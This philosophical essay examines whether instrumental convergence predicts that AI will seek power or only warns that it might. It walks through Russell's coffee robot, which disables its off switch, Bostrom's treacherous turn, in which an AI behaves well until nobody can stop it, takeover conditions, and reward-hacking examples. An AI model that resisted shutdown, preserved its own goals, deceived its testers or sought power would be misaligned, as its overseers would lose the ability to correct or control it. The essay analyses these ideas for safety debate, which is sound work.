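# Instrumental convergence as a forecast and as a warning about AI power-seeking

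## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what are its two readings?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends, so agents with quite different ends are likely to pursue the same means. The standard example is staying in existence; others are gaining resources, information and influence over what happens next. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out a version of the idea for AI systems in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Much of the case for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI depends on it. If a capable machine has some use for power under almost any goal, it could come into conflict with the people around it even without malice.

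Instrumental convergence can be read as a forecast that capable AI systems will seek power, or as a warning that nobody can yet be sure enough that they will not. People can often use the same sentence to make either claim, so they can easily argue against one and believe they have also answered the other.

### Agents, goals and a cup of coffee

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney describes artificial agents as, roughly, AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model on its own is not much of an agent in this sense, but developers can build it into a larger system that takes an objective in plain language, makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts to what happens. Here, saying that such a system "wants" something means only that it ranks outcomes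 and picks its actions by that ranking, not that it has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. If an agent's final goal is to fetch its owner a coffee, then getting to the kitchen and finding a clean cup are instrumental goals, and staying switched on seems to be one too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this example famous. He argued in Scientific American that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper on machines that people can turn off, points out that even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from reaching its goal.

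To work out what the agent will actually do, one needs a theory of choice, and most of this literature borrows expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act:

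EU(A) = Σ P(o, if the agent does A) × U(o)

U(o) is a number for how strongly the agent prefers outcome o. An expected-utility agent picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose that a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the agent and no coffee is worth 0, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will press the off switch before the agent gets back. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch first, the coffee is certain and its expected utility is 1, so an agent that cares about nothing else disables the switch.

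Now suppose the agent also dislikes tampering, so it values coffee it got by disabling the switch less than coffee it got without tampering. If coffee with tampering is still worth 0.95, the agent disables the switch. If it is worth 0.7, the agent leaves the switch alone and risks getting no coffee. Both versions of the agent rank the three outcomes in the same order (coffee without tampering, coffee with tampering, no coffee), but they choose differently because the gaps between the outcomes differ. The encyclopedia makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it beats leaving it by 5 to 4 on one set of utilities and loses by 4 to 4.4 on another, although both sets rank the outcomes in the same order.

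The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine would see that a cup of coffee is not worth a fight with its owner. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not how likely any goal is, so a brilliant coffee agent might or might not care about its owner.

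### The inference inside Bostrom's definition

Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent when attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. In the same sentence, he says this implies that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The five candidates he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's final goals is the least obvious. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from retraining it to fetch tea, because it would then stop fetching coffee.

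Bostrom says little explicitly about power in his paper, but Tarsney observes that many if not all of the usual candidates for convergent instrumental goals fit under that heading. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to influence outcomes. An agent that disables its off switch is seeking power in this sense because it is keeping an ability it already has.

Bostrom's word "implying" joins two claims that need separate support. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes them as Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for many goals and many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. In the coffee case, disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee from 0.9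 to 1 for every version of the agent, but the version with the strong dislike of tampering does not disable it. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. It does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

An agent might fail to pursue something useful to it for reasons other than competing values. According to *no coffee if dead*, a short reference entry on Russell's slogan, the agent will resist shutdown by default, unless measures are taken to prevent this, and provided it understands that it can't deliver the coffee if it is off. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists more conditions for the extreme case in which an AI tries to take over the world. The AI must be able to plan, its behaviour must come from its planning,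 it must stick to the plan, and its search through possible plans must include a takeover plan. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help bring them about. An agent that has to deliver the coffee within five minutes gains nothing from world domination if that takes longer. Finally, the AI's incentives must favour the attempt, given its chance of success, its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, and how content it would be with the best harmless alternative.

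The inference from "would help with most goals" to "many agents are likely to pursue it" may still be good, and Tarsney, among others, has tried to make it precise. But the inference needs premises about agents as well as facts about what would help them.

Disabling an off switch also falls far short of AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Official documents more often use the wider term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, applies it to AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues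 that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Instrumental convergence bears mainly on the narrower case of takeover. Thorstad points out that Goal Pursuit is too weak to support an argument for takeover, because it leaves open how much power the agents would pursue. Such an argument requires showing that agents are likely to pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

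### The forecast and the warning

On the predictive reading, instrumental convergence is the forecast that capable AI agents will probably seek power unless something prevents it. On the precautionary reading, it is the warning that nobody can rule out power-seeking with enough confidence, given the stakes. Someone who accepts the forecast expects the coffee agent to disable its switch if it can and nobody has taken steps against it. Someone who accepts only the warning has no settled expectation about the agent, but thinks nobody knows enough about it to leave the switch within its reach.

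| | Predictive reading | Precautionary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Capable AI agents will probably seek power unless something prevents it | Nobody can rule out power-seeking with the confidence that the stakes demand |
| What would count against it | Capable agents that know how to gain power, have the chance, face no special safeguard and mostly leave it alone; or a sound argument that they would | Evidence good enough to justify the required confidence; or proof that the stakes are lower, so that less confidence will do |
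| Contribution to a takeover estimate | A high probability for the step from "capable agents exist" to "some of them seek power" | No figure of its own, only a reason not to put that step near zero |
| Action it could support | Treating power-seeking as the default, and holding agents back until a specific remedy works | Tests, monitoring, keeping off switches out of reach, perhaps delay |

The words "unless something prevents it" can make the forecast impossible to test. Suppose that developers train the coffee agent to be helpful, and it lets people switch it off. One could say either that the forecast failed or that the training prevented what would otherwise have happened. If every well-behaved agent is treated as a case of successful prevention, no observation could count against the forecast, so whoever makes it has to state beforehand what counts as prevention. It would be reasonable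 to include measures aimed specifically at power-seeking, and to treat the ordinary training that makes an agent useful as part of the default.

The warning has a similar weakness, because "the confidence that the stakes demand" has no definite meaning until somebody names a level. For a coffee robot in an office, 99 per cent might be enough, but for a system that could take over the world, a cautious person might want a level so close to 100 per cent that no feasible test could establish it. Evidence would then have no bearing on the warning, just as it has none on a forecast that counts all good behaviour as prevention.

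A takeover estimate is a stated probability of an AI takeover, or of a catastrophe caused by one. The simplest kind multiplies the chances that people build sufficiently capable agents, that such agents seek power on a large scale, and that they succeed. If the forecast covers power-seeking on that scale, it provides a value for the second of these chances. The warning doesn't provide a value, but it is a reason to object when someone sets that chance near zero without evidence.

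Both readings can justify an easy precaution, such as moving the off switch to another room, but they differ on more burdensome ones. Keeping a useful coffee agent off the market for years is easy to defend if the agent will probably disable its off switch, but much harder to defend if we can say only that it might.

### Three strengths of the warning

The word "warning" can hide at least three claims.

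The weakest claim is that power-seeking is possible. The coffee arithmetic shows this for an idealised agent, which disables the switch under some assignments of utility. But many possible things aren't worth spending money to prevent, and knowing only that power-seeking is possible doesn't help us tell whether it is one of them.

A stronger claim is that the probability of power-seeking is not negligible. This is a positive claim about the world, so it needs its own evidence, some reason to think that the coffee agents people actually build will be among those that tamper. It is still far weaker than the forecast that agents will probably seek power, since even a two per cent chance is not negligible if the harm is great enough.

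The remaining claim is that the evidence does not entitle anyone to great confidence that power-seeking will not happen. Tarsney states a version of this in an argument whose overall weight he leaves open. He writes that if agents with most possible goals tend by default to pursue something, one should not be "extremely confident" before deployment that a new agent will not pursue it too. He supports this with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of being sure that one has given an agent the right values before it acts in the real world.

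How much the claim about probability differs from the claim about confidence depends on what "probability" means. If it means physical chance, the two can differ widely. A lift that nobody has inspected for ten years may have a sound cable, and so only a tiny chance of falling, but nobody in the building is entitled to great confidence that it is safe. If "probability" means the degree of belief that the evidence supports, the two claims are nearly the same. Someone whose evidence does not justify being 99.9 per cent sure that the coffee agent will leave its switch alone should apparently put the chance of tampering above one in a thousand, unless she holds that the evidence is too thin to support any figure.

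The precautionary reading is the claim about confidence, and the stakes determine how much confidence is enough. Much confusion comes from switching between the three claims. For example, a speaker may call for burdensome measures because the danger is not negligible, then, when challenged, defend only the claim that it is possible.

### Undercutting and rebutting objections

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which an objection can defeat a reason for believing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a short account of the distinction. A rebutting objection gives reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting objection only removes the support for it. The philosopher Matthew McGrath says that a rebutter targets the proposition itself and an undercutter targets the connection between the proposition and the ground for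 believing it.

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock gives the example of an object that looks red. Suppose it is a jumper in a shop, and you believe it is red because it looks red. Then you notice that the shop has red lamps, which would make a white jumper look red too. This undercuts your belief by removing your reason for it, but you have not learnt that the jumper is some other colour, since red jumpers also look red under red lamps. If you then find a label that reads "white", you have a rebutter.

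Suppose someone predicts that the coffee agent will disable its switch because this would help it get the coffee. An undercutter would be the reply that the agent may care about other things, so the fact that disabling the switch would help is not enough to show that the agent will do it. A rebutter would be a record of a thousand trials in which the agent could reach the switch but never touched it, at least for situations that resemble the trials.

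What we should believe after an undercutting objection depends on what we knew beforehand. With the jumper, we should fall back on the share of jumpers that are red, which is some way above zero. For capable AI agents there is no agreed figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. This matters because much of the recent philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence is undercutting. Tarsney describes the objections of Thorstad and of another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, as primarily negative. Both find a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power by default, and neither says he has a comprehensive case that they will not.

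## Did its proponents state it as a forecast or as a warning?

Thorstad and Gallow object to instrumental convergence as a forecast, so it matters whether the people who popularized the idea made one. Most of them did, nearly always conditionally. Some also gave the warning, occasionally within a page of the forecast, so readers could form quite different ideas of what they had claimed.

### Omohundro's chess robot

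In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) forecast that a number of drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". They include a drive to improve oneself and a drive to turn one's goals into a clear utility function. For example, he wrote that a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions.

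The word "explicitly" makes Omohundro's forecast bolder than it may seem. Suppose the makers of an advanced chess robot never think about its off switch, and ordinary training happens to leave the robot willing to let people use it. The robot would be evidence against his forecast, because nobody explicitly counteracted anything. The wording also gives at least some idea of what counts as prevention.

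Eight years later, Omohundro (2016) restated the argument in different words in a blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If your goal is to play good chess and you can't play when you are off, he wrote, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This "should" is advice to a chess player who cares about nothing else. To predict what a robot will do, one must also assume that it follows good advice and has no other goal that outweighs that advice. Omohundro had expected people to respond by working out how to design safe systems. Instead, he recalls, some audience members stood up red in the face and screamed. Designing safe systems doesn't require accepting the forecast, since an engineer might well design against a fault that she thinks has only a one-in-twenty chance of occurring.

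### Bostrom's two kinds of sentence

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that people sometimes resist by willpower. He points out that one would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

But Bostrom's paper is also about prediction. He lists three ways to predict what would motivate a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. If its designers were competent enough to give it the goals they wanted, one can look at those goals. If it is a copy of a human mind, one can look at that human's motives. Or one can reason from convergent instrumental goals, which may reveal some of its more immediate objectives even to someone who knows almost nothing about its final goals. He thinks this last method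 works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He later denies that the agent's specific actions are easy to predict, but writes, "What is predictable is that the convergent instrumental values would be pursued".

That is a forecast, though he qualifies it. Agents that can't easily gather and use resources may not find it worth gathering more, and the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. His strongest claims are about what he calls a superintelligent singleton, one with no serious rivals. He says a superintelligence that is unsure whether it has rivals faces strategic complications that nobody fully understands.

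In the conclusions that immediately follow, Bostrom turns to warning. He writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would avoid infringing on human interests. Someone could agree that we shouldn't take this for granted while having no idea what the machine will do.

Bostrom (2014) reused this passage two years later in *Superintelligence*, with some firmer wording. In the paper, instrumental convergence "suggests" that we cannot blithely assume such restraint, and in the book it "entails" this. In the paper, it is "probably technically easier" to build a machine that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, and in the book it is "in fact technically a lot easier". But his conclusion about the pi machine is still a limit on what we may assume.

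The forecast that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue unlimited resources implies the warning that nobody should assume the next one won't, but not the reverse. An author who believes the forecast can therefore consistently state both. A critic who refutes the forecast removes one ground for the warning but must still ask whether it has others.

### "The default outcome"

The passage Gallow singles out comes a page earlier in the book, in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?". There, Bostrom combines the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the idea that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. From these he sketches "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the extinction of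 intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom as writing "the default outcome", but the first printing, from 2014, has "a plausible default outcome". The philosopher Nicholas Agar also quotes it that way in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). Gallow may be correctly quoting a later printing in which Bostrom changed the wording. The difference matters because there can be several plausible default outcomes, and someone who fears one of them has not said that it is the most likely.

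"Default" can mean what happens if nobody intervenes, or what one should expect. A default in the former sense can be rare. An office printer's default might be single-sided, for example, even though nearly everyone who uses it switches to double-sided. Bostrom seems mostly to mean the former sense, since he says that the first superintelligence may have some random or very simple final goal "absent a special effort". How probable catastrophe is then depends on whether people will make that effort and whether it will work, and he devotes much of the rest of the book to those questions.

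Bostrom hedges the parts of his summary to different degrees. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, it "could easily" have goals quite unlike ours, and it "would likely have instrumental reasons" to go on acquiring resources without limit. "Likely" here describes having reasons, which an agent may not act on. The coffee agent that strongly dislikes tampering, for example, has a reason to disable its off switch but leaves it alone. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct, but he admits loose ends, including whether the people running the project could shape the machine's values.

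We can take these hedges seriously because he says in his preface that he placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately, and that many of the book's points are probably wrong. But he also makes unhedged predictions there, such as that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

Bostrom comes closest to a pure warning in his account of the "treacherous turn". A sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would behave well while it is weak so that people release it, and would act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom argues against the plan of watching a system in a closed test environment and trusting it if it behaves. Friendly and unfriendly systems would both behave well there, so the testers would learn little about which kind they have. This is an argument about what evidence can establish,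 but it relies on a conditional forecast about what an unfriendly agent would do. If it is applied without limit, no amount of good behaviour could ever reassure anybody.

Agar accuses Bostrom of running together two claims. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of making humanity extinct, and that we could then probably do little to stop it. The second is only that we could probably do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed this goal. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support the second claim, but that only the first would justify delaying AI research. He is right that the second claim alone is a poor reason for delay, just as "if the dam breaks, the village will flood" is a poor reason to evacuate the village. But he doesn't consider that Bostrom may be arguing that we lack good grounds for confidence that a superintelligence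 wouldn't form this goal.

Agar answers that we have a rational expectation of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, much as electric car makers in 2016 could expect to build longer-range batteries before they knew how. He contrasts this with going back in time to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus*, where no existing trend points towards a solution. His argument responds directly to the warning by giving a reason for confidence, although he grants that it does not reduce the risk to zero. Its strength depends on whether controlling a superintelligence is like improving a battery.

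### Yudkowsky and Carlsmith

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is much less ambiguous. Gallow calls Bostrom less committal than Yudkowsky and quotes a 2023 statement by Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything remotely like current circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. He adds that this "is the obvious thing that would happen", not some remote chance.

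Yudkowsky himself rules out reading this as a mere warning. Omohundro's forecast applies only if nobody explicitly counteracts the drives, whereas Yudkowsky's applies to current circumstances, in which people are already trying to make AI safe. He must therefore expect their efforts to fail. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish that present methods do not work, so he needs that as a further premise.

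In 2008 Yudkowsky made a more modest point. He imagined a map of all possible minds, with every human inside a tiny circle in one corner, and concluded that this enormous space of possibilities "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". By this rule, we can't infer that a machine will be kind or ambitious just because those traits are common in people.

Gallow places Joe Carlsmith among the forecasters too, saying he concludes that the disempowerment of humanity is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith's framework is more guarded, because it makes an attempted takeover depend on several conditions about how the AI plans, how far ahead it cares about outcomes, and what else it could do. A reader can accept the framework and still think that one of the conditions will usually fail.

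### The 2019 exchange

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a September 2019 argument among several well-known researchers in the comments under a Facebook post. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, had shared a short article that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote for Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence does not produce such a drive "any more than horns do".

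A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that the people who worry have a different reason. They think power and survival are instrumental goals for almost any final goal. He said an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown unless its makers did something special to counteract this.

Stuart Russell then restated his coffee example as a small Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The only reward is for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy necessarily includes pressing the button. He called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said the agent would need no hatred or built-in survival instinct to do it.

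The calculation is short. Let p be the chance that the human switches the agent off before it delivers the coffee, let the coffee be worth 1, and suppose that the button always works and costs nothing to press:

EU(leave the human alone) = 1 − p

EU(press the button) = 1

Pressing the button is better for every p above zero, so Russell is right about this model. But "however small" holds only if pressing the button has no downside. If it took time and the agent preferred its coffee sooner, pressing would no longer be better when p was small enough.

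Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked LeCun what he made of this, and LeCun gave five replies.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent and powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only someone incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms to the objective to prevent unforeseen bad behaviour.
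4. Even the most intelligent machine is open to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

These replies dispute different steps of the argument. The point about delivered coffee limits the forecast to the time before the agent reaches its goal. Bostrom had tried to address that limit in 2012 with the example of an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. It could keep using resources to check and recheck that it had really made them, as long as it had no better use for those resources. In his points about safeguards and new terms, LeCun denies that competent people would build Russell's agent. His last two points concern whether a rogue machine would succeed, so they are arguments against a takeover but not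 against the claim that the machine would try.

Zador objected to calling the attack on the human optimal. If the robot is not omnipotent, killing people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell's model can include this risk as r, the chance that pressing the button goes wrong and the agent gets no coffee. The expected utility of pressing is then 1 − r, so the agent presses only if r is smaller than p, the chance that the human switches it off. If p is 1 per cent and r is 5 per cent, leaving the human alone has an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for attacking. If the robot is omnipotent, Zador said, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

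Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, as if arguing that 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He also noted that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. This is a strong point, since using the forcefield is still power-seeking even though it spares the human. Zador gave a better answer later in the thread, where he compared the killer robot to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a particularly natural or likely one.

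That remark comes close to the question both of them needed to ask, which is how often capable agents would be in a situation where pressing the button is optimal. Russell had shown that it is optimal in one model, and Zador had described circumstances in which it is not, but neither result is enough to answer the question. Answering it requires specifying the environment, assigning probabilities to the possible objectives, and calculating the probability that seeking power is optimal. A trained agent might not do what is optimal, so one also needs the probability that training produces power-seeking.

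LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted was true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi agreed that designers would add guidelines and priorities, but called aligning machines with human values a research challenge. Russell answered that people build misaligned machines "all the time", because the usual method is to fix an objective and optimise it, as in social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

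By this stage they were arguing more about engineering than about the coffee robot. LeCun suggested that they might all accept that objectives have unforeseen consequences and need updating. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something that had a bad objective, could not be modified, and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. He also argued that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That was fair in 2019, but it is badly out of date now that developers build language models into systems that plan and act.

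Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador may have disagreed with Russell partly because they were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to take such a risk. If so, both LeCun and Russell could have been right, since LeCun was disputing the forecast while Russell was defending the warning.

Bengio's diagnosis can't fully explain the disagreement, though. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given a figure, and they differed from Russell about the odds as well as about how much risk to accept. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine, while LeCun expected AI systems to be much easier to control than people and organisations. The diagnosis may fit Bengio's own position best. He thought it reasonable to expect a solution, but wanted more research because he found it hard to "completely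 deny" that future systems might foil attempts to give them safe objectives.

### When talk of incentives misleads

Gallow accuses people who discuss instrumental convergence informally of a motte-and-bailey. In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe claim that resembles it when attacked, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

Gallow worries about the word "incentivised". People say that a superintelligent agent will be incentivised to gain things such as resources, and immediately infer that it will probably pursue them. They might mean that resources would be useful to the agent if it had them, which is fairly easy to show. Or they might mean that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, which depends on the downsides, the chance of failure and what else it could do. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but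 he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

The word "power" can hide the same unsupported inference. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no drawbacks, then it is useful by definition. But so are birthday candles with no drawbacks, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent robots will have them.

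Russell moved from a reason to a prediction in a magazine interview that LeCun pasted into the 2019 debate. He told Vanity Fair that if you give a machine any goal, "it has a reason to preserve its own existence", and in the next sentence that if you threaten it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". He said nothing in between about the machine's other goals or the risks of violence. In his decision process, he fills that gap by stipulating that the agent cares only about coffee and has a button that works, but in the interview he presented the claim as true of any goal.

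Gallow separates the claim that something is useful to an agent from the claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Confusing these claims is different from moving from the forecast to the warning, because both claims are about the agent, while the warning is about what people are entitled to believe. A forecaster could confuse the two claims without ever retreating to the warning.

Someone can honestly hold both readings. A doctor might tell a patient that a mole is probably cancerous, and that even if she is wrong, nobody can be sure enough to leave it in. If a colleague then shows that her reason for "probably" was bad, she may fall back on the second statement. That still justifies removing the mole and testing it, but she can no longer recommend chemotherapy. The charge of motte-and-bailey is fair against someone who uses the forecast to justify a drastic measure, retreats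 to the warning when challenged, and still recommends the measure.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the forecast and treating the warning as refuted too. Gallow avoids this, as does Crawford (2023) on the Roots of Progress blog. Gallow attributes to Bostrom the conclusion that superintelligence is "likely" to lead to catastrophe, which is stronger than the hedged passage in the book, but he grants that the biases he finds in rational choice may give some reason to worry. Crawford takes his opponents to be arguing that power-seeking might be "almost inevitable" in sufficiently advanced AI, which he notes is a key part of the case for slowing or halting AI development. He finds no strong basis for that claim in theory or experiment, but adds that this "doesn't prove that we'll never see it".

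An advocate of a halt might cite that concession and keep calling for a halt. If she had originally argued from near-inevitability, she would be doing just what Gallow complains of. Crawford's criticism would not undermine her position if she had argued from uncertainty all along, but she would still have to show that uncertainty is enough to justify a halt.

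## Does being useful for most goals make power likely to be pursued?

Bostrom thought you could predict part of an intelligent, rational agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants, because some means help with nearly every end. Predicting that the agent will seek power requires an inference from "power would help it" to "it will try to gain power".

### How much power, and at what cost

Gallow points out that an agent may not pursue what would be useful to it if the drawbacks are too great. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks than we do. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires, and nobody who accepts the orthogonality thesis should infer those desires from its intelligence.

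His answer works better for some drawbacks of seeking power than for others. An agent that needs ten years to become rich gives up whatever else it could have done in that time. A faster agent gives up less, whatever its goals are in almost every case. But being faster doesn't make lying more acceptable to an agent that hates lying.

Thorstad adds a third claim to Goal Realization (some things would help with most goals) and Goal Pursuit (many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things). The third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The man who wouldn't rob a bank still wants his monthly pay, so he pursues money to some degree. But hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find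 the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

One argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will build misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that this definition includes a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, while the argument requires much worse misalignment. The agent might care far too little about whether humans lose control, or it might value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

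Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open with them. But these were very simple systems, and he doubts that such errors will become catastrophic in systems that understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

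A refusal in conversation shows that a model can recognise a moral objection, but not that it would act on that objection when it had a task to finish. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that advanced agents will be safe. Thorstad does not need to show that they will be, because he argues only that nobody has shown misalignment will be severe enough to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Gallow and Thorstad mostly don't challenge Goal Realization. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes a version of it, the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources "promotes" almost any goal. Promoting a goal presumably means raising the chance of achieving it relative to some baseline. Sharadin finds counterexamples to several baselines, including doing nothing, and concludes that promotion always compares one act with another. Getting extreme resources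 rather than none does promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two. A general reason to get extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. If you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar will do as well as a million. Sharadin compares the argument to a warning about Brett, who, almost whatever his goals are, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. We needn't avoid Brett unless those two options are likely to be the only ones he has.

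One could reply that a million dollars would help a little with getting the gum, since the corner shop might be shut and a millionaire could pay someone to find another. An agent that cared only about gum should then take the million if it were free. It usually won't be, so Gallow's point about costs applies again. One could also argue that companies will give AI agents open-ended goals, such as increasing profits, for which more resources are nearly always better. Sharadin considers a similar reply and objects that it gives up Bostrom's claim to be reasoning without knowledge of the agent's goals. That objection is fair against Bostrom, but a forecaster who knows something about the goals can use that knowledge.

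### Drawing desires at random

To test the forecast under complete ignorance, Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function D, which gives each possible world W a number D(W). The higher the number, the better that world satisfies the agent. He says that an agent's desires are "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

1. We expect the same value, μ, for every world.
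2. Each number is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

The agent then ranks its acts by expected utility, where D(W) is the utility of world W and P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent performs act A.

Gallow proves that for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around μ, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds whatever the acts accomplish, so the agent is as likely to prefer disabling an off switch as leaving it alone.

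This is consistent with the arithmetic of the coffee agent, which gained by disabling its switch, because we knew that agent wanted coffee and didn't care how it got it. Gallow's worlds are detailed enough to include the agent's own choice, so coffee after tampering and coffee without tampering are different worlds, and a randomly drawn agent may greatly prefer either. He thinks this is the right way to model an agent in the real world. If an agent wants to calculate digits of pi, we shouldn't rule out that it would rather keep calculating than stop to use humanity's atoms for something else.

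The third condition is the hardest to accept. It implies that knowing an agent loves a world with a million paperclips gives us no information about whether it would love a world that differs only in having one more. Recognisable goals don't work like that. A paperclip maximiser ranks every world by how many paperclips it contains, so we can infer many of its preferences from a few, and resources help it because they lead to many of the worlds it likes. Bostrom had agents of this kind in mind. Gallow has shown that ignorance about an agent's desires doesn't support the forecast if we model that ignorance by treating its desires about different worlds as independent, but someone might prefer a different model.

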